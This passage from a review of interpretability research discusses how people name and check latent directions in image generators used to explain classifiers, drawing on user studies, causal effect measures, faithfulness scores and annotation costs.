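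Asking for more words also adds noise. Workers who had only one thing to report still had to fill three spaces, which may be why 10% of the words for the "glasses" direction were about hair. A side change that appears in a quarter of the words is worth checking, but one that appears in 1% could be a stray answer.

A second round of annotation can help resolve this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) used one for concepts inside a language model, where annotators saw lists of typical words instead of pictures. Nine people wrote 303 names for 100 concepts. For 34 of those concepts, annotators then rated sets of five candidate names: two written by people, one produced by a language model, and two that belonged to closely related concepts. Including names from related concepts makes it harder for a vague name to score well. A similar round for a latent coordinate could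 show people the animation again and have them rate both "glasses" and "glasses and lighter skin", which would prompt them to look at the skin.

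## Do people who see a traversal understand the coordinate?

People can agree on a word for a change without knowing what the coordinate will do to the next image. Someone who understands a coordinate should be able to judge its value from a new picture or set it to get a picture they want. Ross and colleagues tested both abilities. Participants who judged values had rows or groups of still images to help them, while those who made pictures had live sliders.

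### Guessing a value, rebuilding a picture

In the guessing task, a participant saw one image and had to say whether a hidden coordinate was low, medium or high. "Low" meant a value between the 1st and 5th percentiles of the dataset, "medium" between the 48th and 52nd, and "high" between the 95th and 99th. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Some participants could consult traversals from five base images, each showing seven values of the coordinate. Others could consult exemplars, eight sample images for each level. Everyone answered two questions per coordinate and learned the correct answer after each one.

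In the rebuilding task, which Ross and colleagues call interactive reconstruction, the screen showed two images from the same generator. The participant moved the sliders, one per coordinate, to turn the first image into the second. A percentage showed how closely the images agreed, and a question ended when it reached 90%. After 30 seconds of trying, the participant could skip it. For dSprites, the agreement was 1 minus the distance

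$$d(x, x') = \frac{\sum_i |x_i - x'_i|}{\sum_i \left(|x_i| + |x'_i|\right)}$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels. If two white shapes of 100 pixels each overlap in 80 pixels, they differ in 40 pixels out of 200, so $d = 0.2$ and the agreement is 80%. To finish, the participant would need an overlap of 90 pixels.

The second dataset, Sinelines, contains curves of 64 points instead of pictures:

$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5)$$

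The five factors are the slope and height of a line and the amplitude, frequency and phase of a wave. Each dataset had three models with five coordinates each: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and a "ground-truth" generator whose coordinates are the real factors. The autoencoder was heavily entangled according to DCI and MIG, the two disentanglement scores. A sound test of understanding should therefore favour the ground-truth generator. Ross and colleagues recruited 90 crowd workers, 15 for each combination of dataset and task version, and each person worked with all three models.

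| Share of questions solved | Autoencoder | VAE | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding, dSprites | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Rebuilding, Sinelines | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Guessing from exemplars, dSprites | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Guessing from exemplars, Sinelines | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Guessing from traversals, dSprites | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The rebuilding task ranked the models in the expected order on both datasets. The guessing task with exemplars ranked the autoencoder last on dSprites and first on Sinelines. With traversals on dSprites, the ground-truth generator barely beat the autoencoder.

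Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests and divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by that number, so only p-values below about 0.00011 counted as significant. The differences in completion between the autoencoder and the ground-truth generator in the rebuilding task were significant on both datasets, but no difference in the guessing task was. The autoencoder's lead on Sinelines in that task had a p-value of 0.003, which would count as significant in a study with a single test. With 15 people per condition and such a strict threshold, failure to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there is none. A better reason to distrust the guessing task is that its ranking of the models reversed between the two datasets.

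Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether each coordinate made sense. With exemplars from dSprites, the average was 3.86 for the autoencoder and 3.80 for the ground-truth generator. On Sinelines, it was 3.73 for both. People who looked at still images felt that they understood entangled coordinates about as well as clean ones, so an annotator's sense of having understood a strip is poor evidence that they did understand it.

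However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of sliders. Ross and colleagues designed the guessing task to break several of their own principles. It shows one coordinate at a time, places the help in a separate part of the screen, and gives feedback only after an answer. The rebuilding task differs on all these points and also asks people to do something different. Some of the gap between the two tasks may come from these differences and not from the sliders.

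### Why still images misled people

Accuracy in the guessing task was close to 100% for ground-truth coordinates such as shape, size and slope, but only about chance for rotation and phase. Both are circular, so the "low" and "high" pictures are nearly identical because a shape rotated by almost 360 degrees looks like one that has hardly rotated. Someone could understand that the coordinate rotates the shape and still be unable to answer.

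Other Sinelines questions were hard because the factors interact. If the amplitude $z_3$ is close to zero, changing the frequency $z_4$ has almost no visible effect. If the frequency is low and the phase is zero, $\sin(z_4 t)$ is close to $z_4 t$, and the curve becomes

$$x_t \approx (z_1 + z_3 z_4)\, t + z_2$$

When the base curve's frequency is so low that the wave looks like a line, raising the amplitude makes the line steeper, just as raising the slope would. A traversal from this curve would lead an honest annotator to label the amplitude coordinate "slope". With sliders, the annotator could raise the frequency first, then raise the amplitude and see the wave grow.

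The layout of a strip also matters. In the traversal version for dSprites, participants struggled with the coordinate that moves a shape sideways, but got nearly every question right about the one that moves it up and down. The pictures in a strip run from left to right, so sideways movement is easy to miss, while vertical movement stands out. With exemplars, which have no such order, accuracy on both coordinates fell between those two results. Ross and colleagues suggest that changes in position are better shown over time than across space. An animation also does this, without a slider.

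People could also answer correctly without forming any idea of what the coordinate changes. In think-aloud sessions, one participant began by forming hypotheses but found them irrelevant to the decisions. Another matched the test image to the most similar example. On Sinelines, the autoencoder's "high" and "low" examples varied so little that matching was sometimes trivial, which helps explain the autoencoder's score of 0.81. People may also be able to pass the matching test for StylEx without understanding the coordinate.

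Uneven steps can distort a strip in another way. *A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026), which compares 51 systems, points out that equal steps in a latent space often produce very unequal visible changes. Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *UniSlider*, describe three symptoms in sliders that control how strongly a text instruction edits a photograph. There are dead zones where almost nothing happens, jumps where a lot happens at once, and reversals where moving forward partly undoes the edit. Their system aims for a visible distance $D$ from the original that grows in proportion to the slider value $s$:

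$$D(x_0, x_s) = s\, D(x_0, x_1)$$

They first train an adapter to come close to this, then close the remaining gap by repeatedly splitting the interval with the largest visible change. The same idea would work for a latent traversal. Suppose setting a coordinate to −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 produces images at distances of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 from the first. Most of the change falls between 0 and 1.5, so the next image to generate is the one at 0.75. An annotator who saw only the original five images might describe a gradual change as abrupt. Respacing the images cannot fix a reversal, though. It also hides how quickly the coordinate takes effect, so the strip should still show the latent values.

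### Labels for handwritten digits

For MNIST, where nobody knows the true factors, Ross and colleagues used the rebuilding task to compare models. They recruited 105 crowd workers, 15 for each of seven models, and lowered the required agreement to 75%. Among models with five continuous coordinates, participants completed 38% of the questions with the autoencoder, 40% with the VAE, 51% with InfoGAN and 62% with β-TCVAE. The highest rate, 73%, came from a semi-supervised β-TCVAE with an additional control for which digit appears. The model learned that control from labels, so its meaning was clear from the start. The difference in completion rate between this model and the autoencoder had a p-value of 0.0006, which missed the strict threshold, but the difference in a measure of total error over time met it.

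The real gap is probably larger than the one in these figures, because Ross and colleagues excluded people who had not rebuilt any of the seven digits. With ten coordinates, 42% of those who tried the autoencoder stayed in the analysis, compared with 88% for the semi-supervised model. The published completion rates for these two are 0.35 and 0.71. Counting everyone excluded as having solved nothing would lower the rates to about 0.15 and 0.62.

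Ten computer science students also did the task while thinking aloud, and could type a label next to each slider. Five of them worked with five-coordinate models. For the autoencoder, they gave four coordinates one label each, ranging from "thickness" to the puzzling "791", and left the fifth unlabelled. For the semi-supervised model, four people labelled the digit control, all with some version of "number", "digit" or "class". All five described another coordinate as rotating or skewing the digit. They agreed less elsewhere, and for one coordinate, one person wrote "up", another "Widthish" and a third "paint white". For the β-TCVAE, people wrote labels such as "6-7" and "3-5-6", which show that the digit itself changed but not how.

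The other five students worked with ten coordinates. All five wrote "thick" or "thickness" for one coordinate of the semi-supervised model. For coordinates that the training penalty had made inactive, they wrote "ignore", "nothing" or "no". They did not have to invent a change, because a person who moves a slider from end to end and sees no effect can be fairly sure that the coordinate does nothing, at least for that image.

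One participant said it was possible to "understand physically" what some β-TCVAE coordinates were doing but hard to put into words, because "there's not an agreed upon word for it". This person would fail a naming test despite reporting some understanding. The opposite error is also possible, since someone can write "thickness" after seeing one digit get thicker and be wrong about how the next digit will change. Even for the semi-supervised model, average agreement with a statement about understanding many of the coordinates was only 3.6 out of 5, and it fell to 2.4 with ten coordinates. For the five-coordinate autoencoder it was 1.4.

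### Understanding or searching?

Participants can sometimes rebuild a picture without understanding what the sliders do, by moving one until the percentage stops rising and then trying the next. Several did this with the autoencoder, and one found it so easy that they could have held a conversation at the same time.

Ross and colleagues considered whether people always search this way and some models just make the search shorter. The autoencoder can draw a wider range of digits than the other models, which gives people more to search through. But people did better with the semi-supervised model than with β-TCVAE, even though the semi-supervised model draws more accurately and so should also be harder to search. People also improved most consistently from earlier to later questions with the clearer models, as they would if they were learning what the sliders did.

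But the size of the search space is only part of the difficulty. When each slider controls one factor, a slider in the right position can often stay there while the others move, which would shorten the search even for someone who didn't understand the sliders. The think-aloud sessions are therefore better evidence of understanding than the completion rates. While working on the first dSprites question, one participant correctly named all five sliders of the ground-truth generator. With the VAE, they noticed that two sliders moved the shape diagonally, which is consistent with the measured mixing of the VAE's coordinates. With the autoencoder, they could not say what the sliders did.

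All of these results come from simple curves and small black-and-white images, with five or ten coordinates. Ross and colleagues warn that a model with tens or hundreds of coordinates could overwhelm people, and a StyleGAN2 generator has thousands. The agreement percentage was also flawed, since eight of the ten students said it did not match how similar the digits looked. The completion rate is calculated for a whole model, so researchers cannot use it to identify which coordinate people misunderstood.

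### Sliders on faces and animals

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) used the rebuilding task with realistic faces. In it, 138 people used one to ten sliders, each of which moved a StyleGAN2 face along a GANSpace direction. The sliders were plain in half the tasks and had a filmstrip of five previews in the other half. Each filmstrip was in effect a short traversal that started from the current face and changed whenever another slider moved. People could move the sliders in both kinds of task, so the comparison shows what the filmstrips add to the sliders.

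With plain sliders, participants tended to try each one in order, often moving away from the target at first to see what would happen. With preview strips, they chose more selectively and overshot less often. Each additional plain slider raised the number of actions by about 19%, while the coefficients in the published model imply an increase of only about 7% with previews. But the previews made no significant difference to speed, final accuracy or how interpretable people found the sliders. Dang and colleagues conclude that previews help people operate a generator without necessarily being able to explain it. Of the 78 people who answered a question about improvements, 35% wanted labels on the sliders.

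Adding sliders made each one harder to interpret. Each added slider cut the odds of a higher interpretability rating by 34%, so going from one to five would reduce them to about a fifth of their original value. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five. Part of this decline may have come from the order of the sliders, which followed the principal components. Each new slider controlled a direction along which the faces varied less, so its effect may have been harder to see even on its own.

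*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for that reading. In the study, 15 students rebuilt pictures of wild animals with eight filmstrip sliders and with grids of images. The grids varied two directions at once and used directions computed for a small neighbourhood of similar animals. A few students found the sliders harder to interpret further down the screen. Accuracy was similar with both tools, but the grids took more time and actions. With both, students found it slightly unclear which features each control changed, and some again suggested labels. The grids gave people a better starting point and the sliders were better for fine adjustments, but neither removed the need for names.

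In *PolyGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), users first choose contrasting examples, such as short and long hair, and the system computes a direction from the difference. Users therefore know what change to look for before they move along the direction, though it may also change other things. The user study involved a single expert in an engineering task, so it provides little evidence about how well people understand directions in images.

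None of these experiments had one group name coordinates from strips and another name the same coordinates after moving sliders. It is reasonable to infer from the rebuilding results and the MNIST labels that sliders lead to better names, but this remains untested.

### When people can edit what the classifier sees

When a traversal explains a classifier, the viewer has changes in both the picture and the classifier's output to follow. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared an autoencoder's edits of chest X-rays with traditional explanations. Users' confidence in correct positive predictions rose by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, while the 0.04-point rise for false positives was not statistically significant. The 0.15-point rise is small relative to its standard deviation of 0.95, and confidence in a prediction does not show that the user knew which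 feature had changed.

In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025) let people make the edits themselves. They showed 24 participants mock-up explanations of a bird classifier in one static and three interactive forms. The first interactive form had sliders that hid less important details, and the second displayed the name or location of a bird part when the cursor passed over it. The third had six menus that each changed one part of the bird, for example turning a red wing blue, and updated the prediction and its explanation. With two options per menu, $2^6 = 64$ different birds are possible.

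Twenty participants found the editable birds useful for understanding the classifier's reasoning in general, and six used them to correct a misreading of a static explanation. But twelve found them overwhelming, and participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the four forms of explanation. Participants preferred the version that named the parts to both the static and editable versions. The explanations were mock-ups and each trial lasted about two minutes, so the results are mainly about how people explore and what they like.

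In 61 of the 72 trials with editable birds, participants made traversals by hand, changing one part, looking at the effect and restoring it before trying another. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore suggest allowing only one edit at a time. Ross and colleagues instead want people to explore coordinates together, because separate rows hide interactions like the one between amplitude and frequency. An interface could partly meet both aims by letting annotators pick a new base image, then move one slider at a time, resetting it before moving another.

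Free exploration could reduce confirmation bias or make it worse. Kirchler and colleagues recommend it partly as a remedy, since people easily take a heat map as proof that a classifier works as they expected. With their tool, a user forms a hypothesis, edits the face to match it and checks the score. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that interactivity could worsen the bias, because people may keep editing until the explanation fits what they already believed. For instance, an annotator who suspects that a coordinate controls makeup could move the slider until the face looks made up and stop before the jaw changes shape. Requiring every annotator to go through the full range on several preselected faces would make that harder.

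## Does a good name show what the classifier relies on?

Suppose several annotators move a slider through its full range on many faces and all write "glasses", and that raising the coordinate also makes an age classifier more likely to answer "old". A reader who sees the label next to that result could draw three different conclusions from it. The annotators' agreement is good evidence that people see glasses appear, weak evidence that nothing else in the picture changes, and no evidence that the glasses raise the classifier's score, because people can write "glasses" without knowing that there is a classifier.

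Ratings of finished labels have the same limit. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), crowd workers judged labels for single neurons in a vision model. They scored how many of a label's concepts appeared in the unmasked parts of images, and whether the label was too general or too specific. A label could score well on both even if the model's output hardly depended on that neuron.

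### Glasses and grey hair

Older people wear glasses more often than young people do. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) gives this as an example of why attributes become entangled in face generators, and *GANalyzer* (2023) also describes age and glasses as usually entangled. In a hypothetical example, one coordinate adds glasses and, less noticeably, greys the hair. The classifier's logit for "old" rises from −1 for the base image to 1 at the end of the row, so the prediction flips, and everyone names the coordinate "glasses".

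To find out what caused the flip, a researcher needs two pictures that are not in the traversal: one with the glasses but the original hair, and one with grey hair but no glasses. Here are the logits that three invented classifiers might give:

| Picture | Relies mostly on hair | Relies mostly on glasses | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base image | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Glasses only | −0.8 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
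| Grey hair only | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Glasses and grey hair | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first and last rows are the ends of the traversal and are the same for all three classifiers, so only the middle rows distinguish them. The pictures for both middle rows are worth making, because adding glasses alone has no effect on the classifier that requires both features, but removing the glasses from the final picture would flip its prediction back.

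Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the quantity that these pictures measure. For a concept $C$ that is present (1) or absent (0), a classifier $f$ and an image $I$, it is

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

$do(C=1)$ means adding the concept to an image and changing nothing else, rather than selecting images that already have it. If half the faces have grey hair, the effect of glasses on the logit is 0.2 for the first classifier, 1.8 for the second and 1.0 for the third.

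Goyal and colleagues show why images that already have the concept are a poor substitute for images edited to change it. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still did not rely on colour. Recolouring a bar left its output unchanged, so the causal effect of colour was zero. But TCAV, a popular method for scoring how much a concept matters to a network, gave colour a score of 1.0, probably because colour and class were strongly correlated.

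### Changing one thing at a time

Shen and colleagues offer a way to make the missing pictures with the same generator. They find a latent direction of length 1 for each attribute and subtract the part of one that overlaps with the other:

$$n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\, n_2$$

Suppose the unit vector $n_1$ adds glasses, the unit vector $n_2$ greys the hair, and their overlap $n_1^\top n_2$ is 0.4. A step of 1 along $n_1$ then also moves the face 0.4 towards grey hair. Subtracting $0.4n_2$ from $n_1$ removes that movement. This correction works only to the extent that each attribute changes along a straight line in the latent space, and someone must first notice that adding glasses also greys the hair.

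Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues ran into both limits in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020). They used a similar correction to build sets of matched StyleGAN2 faces that differed in skin colour, hair length and gender. Before the correction, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, and afterwards this was much less apparent. But lengthening a man's hair still sometimes gave him a beard. They also discovered, after collecting the annotations, that changing a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings. Nobody had rated the earrings, so the analysis could not account for them.

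Hair length made almost no difference to the gender classifiers' errors on men. Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect that this was because the longer hair came with a beard, and the beard probably did hide a real effect. A side change can therefore cancel out the effect of the named change, as well as produce an effect that people wrongly credit to it. A coordinate that lengthened hair and added a beard might never be listed among those that affect a gender classifier, even if the classifier relied on both.

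Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, describe this problem for a smile classifier. When a direction has a large average effect on the score, the classifier is responding either to the attribute the direction is named after or to something else the edit changed. Their "heavy makeup" direction, for example, often changed the hairstyle or hair colour too. They proposed asking people about every attribute an edit might have changed, including those it was supposed to leave alone.

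Balakrishnan and colleagues did this on a large scale. Five crowd workers rated each image for each of seven attributes and for how fake it looked. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each attribute contributed to the classifiers' errors with the others held fixed. The same method could separate the effect of glasses from that of grey hair in the invented coordinate, if some of the rated faces had one without the other.

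On ordinary photographs of members of parliament, two gender classifiers made most of their errors on dark-skinned women, which suggests that skin colour was part of the cause. On the matched faces, however, skin colour had a negligible effect, while facial hair, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects. Hair length and skin colour were correlated in the photographs of members of parliament, so someone who looked only at those could easily have named the wrong cause.

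### A test with known biases

Natural photographs provide no ground truth about what a classifier relies on. To create one, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues built a dataset called Two4Two for *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022). It shows two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards and Stretchy has it moved outwards, but in a narrow middle range the legs don't identify the animal. In that range, the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour was useful to a classifier. Where the legs did identify the animal, they gave Peekies mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly round ones, although block shape added no further information. Background colour and posture were unrelated to which animal was shown.

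A classifier need not pick up every bias in its training data. Sixt and colleagues therefore redrew images with one property changed and compared the classifier's outputs. They recorded how often the prediction flipped, and how much of the variation in the logit a straight-line relationship with the property could explain ($R^2$):

| Property changed | Predictions that flipped | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
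| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Rounder blocks tended to push the score towards Stretchy, while bending pushed it either way at random, even though the two look about equally important when judged only by flips in the classifier's decision. A flip is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has learned a rule about a property, which supports the consistency check in AttFind, the StylEx search.

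The main study had 240 participants, split equally among three kinds of explanation. One group saw 50 ordinary images sorted into five columns by the classifier's score. Another saw rows of interpolations, in which an animal gradually changed as its score rose. The third saw concepts that an algorithm had found inside the network, each illustrated by example images with some regions highlighted. Everyone watched tutorial videos and then marked five properties as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier.

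The interpolations came from the classifier itself, an invertible neural network. It turns an image $x$ into a list of features $\varphi(x)$, multiplies them by a weight vector $w$ and adds a constant to get the logit. Because the network also runs backwards, the researchers could move the features along $w$ and recover an image:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x) + \alpha w)$$

A step of size $\alpha$ changes the logit by exactly $\alpha\, w^\top w$. The percentages of correct answers were as follows, where guessing would give 50%:

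| Property and correct answer | Sorted images | Interpolations | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position: relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour: relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape: relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background: irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture: irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

People shown the sorted images, which take almost no technique to produce, did far better than people shown the concepts and about as well as people shown the interpolations (p = 0.441 for the difference between sorted images and interpolations). The concept group did worse than guessing on every property. Many in that group expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time, but when the whole animal was highlighted, they could not tell whether its colour, shape or posture was the reason.

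The interpolations made the legs and the colour easier to identify and the background harder, apparently because they changed the background very slightly. Sixt and colleagues measured the changes with a separate network trained to estimate each property from an image on a scale from about 0 to 1. The average changes were 0.66 for leg position, 0.62 for block shape, 0.44 for animal colour and only 0.045 for the background. Even so, 21 participants wrote that they had seen the background change, and 12 of them concluded that it was relevant. Block shape also changed more than colour, although the classifier relied more on colour, so the size of a visible change does not reliably show how much the classifier relies on that property.

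Some mistakes came from how people reasoned. In all three groups, some participants expected every image to fit the rule and argued, for instance, that colour could not matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. Most of them missed the colour bias. Other participants treated colour as a tendency with exceptions, which helped them cope with the images that didn't fit.

The comparison with the sorted images may make the interpolations look slightly better than they are. Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, leaving 192. Nine of the 48 came from the sorted-image group, 18 from the interpolation group and 21 from the concept group. People who misunderstand the task probably answer less accurately, so excluding twice as many from the interpolation group as from the sorted-image group would tend to raise the interpolation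 group's relative score.

The study is only indirect evidence about changing one coordinate at a time. Moving along $w$ changes the legs, shape and colour together, whereas clean coordinates would change them separately, each in its own row with its own scores, and people might do better with that. Participants also chose from a list of five properties instead of naming the changes themselves. The background error is the result most likely to carry over, because when a coordinate has a small side effect, viewers could also attribute a change in score to the wrong property.

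### What the generator adds or leaves out

Sixt and colleagues' network was both classifier and generator, so its pictures could include whatever affected the score. Most traversals depend on a separate generator, which may be unable to draw some properties. The ordinary retinal generator, for example, could not draw the signs of disease. The classifier may therefore still rely on a property that is missing from the list of names.

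A generator can also add objects that often appeared with the intended one in training. Goyal and colleagues warn that their VAE might learn to draw cars whenever it draws a bicycle, so the estimated effect of "bicycle" would include the effect of cars. They compared the VAE's estimates with exact values when they could control how the images were made, but exact values are usually unavailable for ordinary photographs. The problem also arises in medicine, where *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* notes that the study applying StylEx to medical images was not designed to infer causes.

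Balakrishnan and colleagues found that StyleGAN2 mostly generated faces that looked white, reflecting its training photographs. *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)* (2022) reports that this skew also affects traversals, which were less varied when they started from dark-skinned faces. If annotators see mostly light-skinned base images, their name for a coordinate may not describe how it changes other faces.

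### Seeing what one expects

People who know that a classifier predicts age will probably look for glasses, wrinkles and grey hair, because they associate these with age. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) gives some reason for concern, although it tested other kinds of explanation. Nearly 1,000 participants saw heat maps or matching image patches and said whether these convinced them that the classifier's predictions were correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to pick the correct prediction from four, each shown with its explanation, they were right only about 40% of the time in some conditions, compared with 25% for guessing.

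*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) studied explanations that highlight words in a text. Before the study began, its researchers noticed that they too rated an explanation highly when it highlighted the words they would have chosen. They call this "explanation confirmation bias".

None of these experiments asked anyone to name a traversal, and direct evidence on how expectations affect the names seems to be missing. In a simple test, researchers could show two groups the same animation of the coordinate that adds glasses and greys the hair, but tell one group that the classifier predicts age and the other that it predicts eyesight. If the first group mentioned grey hair more often, expectations would be affecting the names. Until someone runs such a test, it seems sensible not to tell annotators the classifier's task where possible. Kim and colleagues took a similar precaution by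 hiding the class labels, so that participants had to use the explanations instead of what they already knew.

### Scoring faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the classifier in fact uses. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, turn this into a number by asking how well the explanation alone can reproduce the classifier's outputs. They study methods that find concepts as directions inside the classifier and give each one an importance for each class. Their measure, SURF, predicts the logit for class $i$ with a weighted sum:

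$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}(x)$$

Here $c_{i,k}(x)$ is how strongly concept $k$ is present in the image, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. SURF then compares the predictions with the classifier's real outputs for every class, both as logits and as probabilities. SURF keeps the formula simple because it stands for the reasoning a person would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If a complicated formula were needed, the person would still not understand the classifier.

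Earlier measures failed a basic test. Kumar and Ahuja scored a perfect explanation, made from the classifier's own final weights, and then replaced parts of it with random numbers. One older measure still gave a perfect score when all the importances were random, because it never used the importances. A version of a second measure reproduced the classifier's top class 9% of the time from the perfect explanation and 98% of the time from a completely random one. SURF's errors were zero for the perfect explanation and large for both randomized explanations.

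None of the seven existing methods tested with SURF turned out to be faithful. On a task with 101 kinds of object, the best method reproduced the top class for 99.2% of images but put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Another method matched the top class for 98.9% of images but misplaced 63% of the probability. Matching or flipping the predicted class is therefore a much easier test than matching the classifier's full output.

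SURF scores directions in a classifier's final layer, not words, and a StyleGAN2 coordinate is outside the classifier. To apply the idea to a name, someone would have to rate each picture for the named property, give the property a fixed weight, and check whether the result matches the classifier's logits. For the invented classifier that relies mostly on hair, giving glasses a weight of 2, starting from −1, produces predicted logits of −1, 1, −1 and 1 for the four pictures in the earlier table. The classifier's actual logits are −1, −0.8, 0.8 and 1, so the average error is 0.9. With "grey hair" and the same weight, the average error is 0.1. Both names have zero error at the two ends of the traversal.

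A named coordinate would also have to be used alongside others, because even an accurate "glasses" coordinate explains only part of an age classifier's output. A high total error could therefore mean that the name is wrong or that other properties are missing from the list. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues avoid this problem by building a new kind of network whose concepts are part of its computation, but that doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier.

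### Checking a name

The most direct check is to make the named change without the generator, for example by drawing glasses onto photographs. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) used mathematical rules for colour to change the skin type of faces. It avoided generators because they learn from biased celebrity photographs and don't change one attribute in isolation. This works for properties that a simple rule can describe, but a rule for "younger" would be hard to write. The edit must also look natural, because a classifier can behave unpredictably on images unlike any it was trained on. Kumar and Ahuja criticise tests that delete a concept by greying out its pixels for this reason.

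Real photographs avoid artificial edits. A researcher could compare the classifier's scores for people with and without glasses whose hair is the same colour, but suitable photographs can be hard to find. The parliamentary portraits included very few light-skinned women with short hair or men with long hair, who were needed to separate hair length from gender and skin colour. People can also miss a bias in real images. Only 59% of Sixt and colleagues' participants found the colour bias when they saw real images in sorted columns.

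A name can also be tested by asking people to predict the classifier's output from it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, developed tests of this kind for classifiers of text and tabular data. People first predicted outputs after seeing examples without explanations, then again after seeing the same examples with explanations. They were tested on new cases, half of which the classifier got wrong, so they couldn't succeed by giving the true answer. In one version, people saw an input and its explanation, then predicted the classifier's output after the input was edited.

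Few explanations helped. One of the five methods resembled a traversal, since it changed an input step by step until the prediction flipped. It raised accuracy on edited inputs by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 63%, but the margin of error was nearly 12 points, so the true effect could be a useful gain or a loss. How highly people rated an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) describes a similar task for images, in which people recognise concepts in a picture and use them to guess the model's output. *ConSim*, by Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, replaces the person with an automated predictor.

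*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that a classifier is easier to predict when it behaves as people expect, whether or not the explanation helped. In ordinary photographs, many people with glasses also have grey hair, so someone using the wrong name would often still predict the right age group. A useful test would include young people with glasses and grey-haired people without them, because the names "glasses" and "grey hair" lead to opposite predictions for those faces.

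## How much work is human naming, and what if only experts can do it?

Before anyone can check a name, somebody has to supply it, and a StyleGAN2 generator has thousands of coordinates. The usual complaint is that naming by hand doesn't scale. Whether that is fair depends on how many coordinates need names, how often people have to repeat the work, and who is able to do it. The direct cost of one round is

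$$\text{cost} = \text{coordinates} \times \text{base images} \times \text{annotators} \times \text{minutes} \times \text{wage}$$

where the minutes are the time one annotator spends on one traversal, and the wage is the pay per minute.

### Six thousand coordinates or ten

Suppose that five annotators each watch every coordinate being varied in five base images, at one minute per traversal. They earn $12 an hour, the rate for crowd workers in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*. The first column covers all the channels that build the picture in a StyleGAN2 face generator, and the second covers ten channels that a search such as AttFind has selected for one classifier.

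| | Every picture-building channel | Ten selected channels |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 6,048 | 10 |
| Traversals to watch | 151,200 | 250 |
| Hours of work | 2,520 | 4.2 |
| Cost | $30,240 | $50 |

The first job would take one person 63 forty-hour weeks, and the second would take a morning. The one-minute figure is a guess, but a different guess would change both columns by the same factor, so the search would still cut the cost by 99.8%. Neither column includes the time to write instructions, discard careless answers or decide whether "eye" and "pupil" are the same name. On the same assumptions, the 5,120 scene descriptions that Schwettmann and colleagues collected would have cost about $1,000.

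The $50 pays for names that apply to only one generator. StylEx trains a new generator for each classifier, and channel 1,000 in one generator is unrelated to channel 1,000 in another. People therefore have to name the channels again whenever someone changes the classifier, retrains the generator or switches from faces to leaves.

Several classifiers could share an ordinary generator, which might make it worthwhile to name every channel once. Compared with spending $50 per classifier, that would save money only after about 605 classifiers, or later if the searches often selected the same channels. Sharing also works only where an ordinary generator can produce the features the classifiers use, as it could for faces but not for retinas.

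Naming coordinates is inexpensive for subjects that lay people know, once a search has selected which ones to name. Even the 40 coordinates needed for cats and dogs would cost only $200 to name. The wait for people to do the naming could matter more, for instance to a developer who retrains a classifier every week.

### How many names can a reader use?

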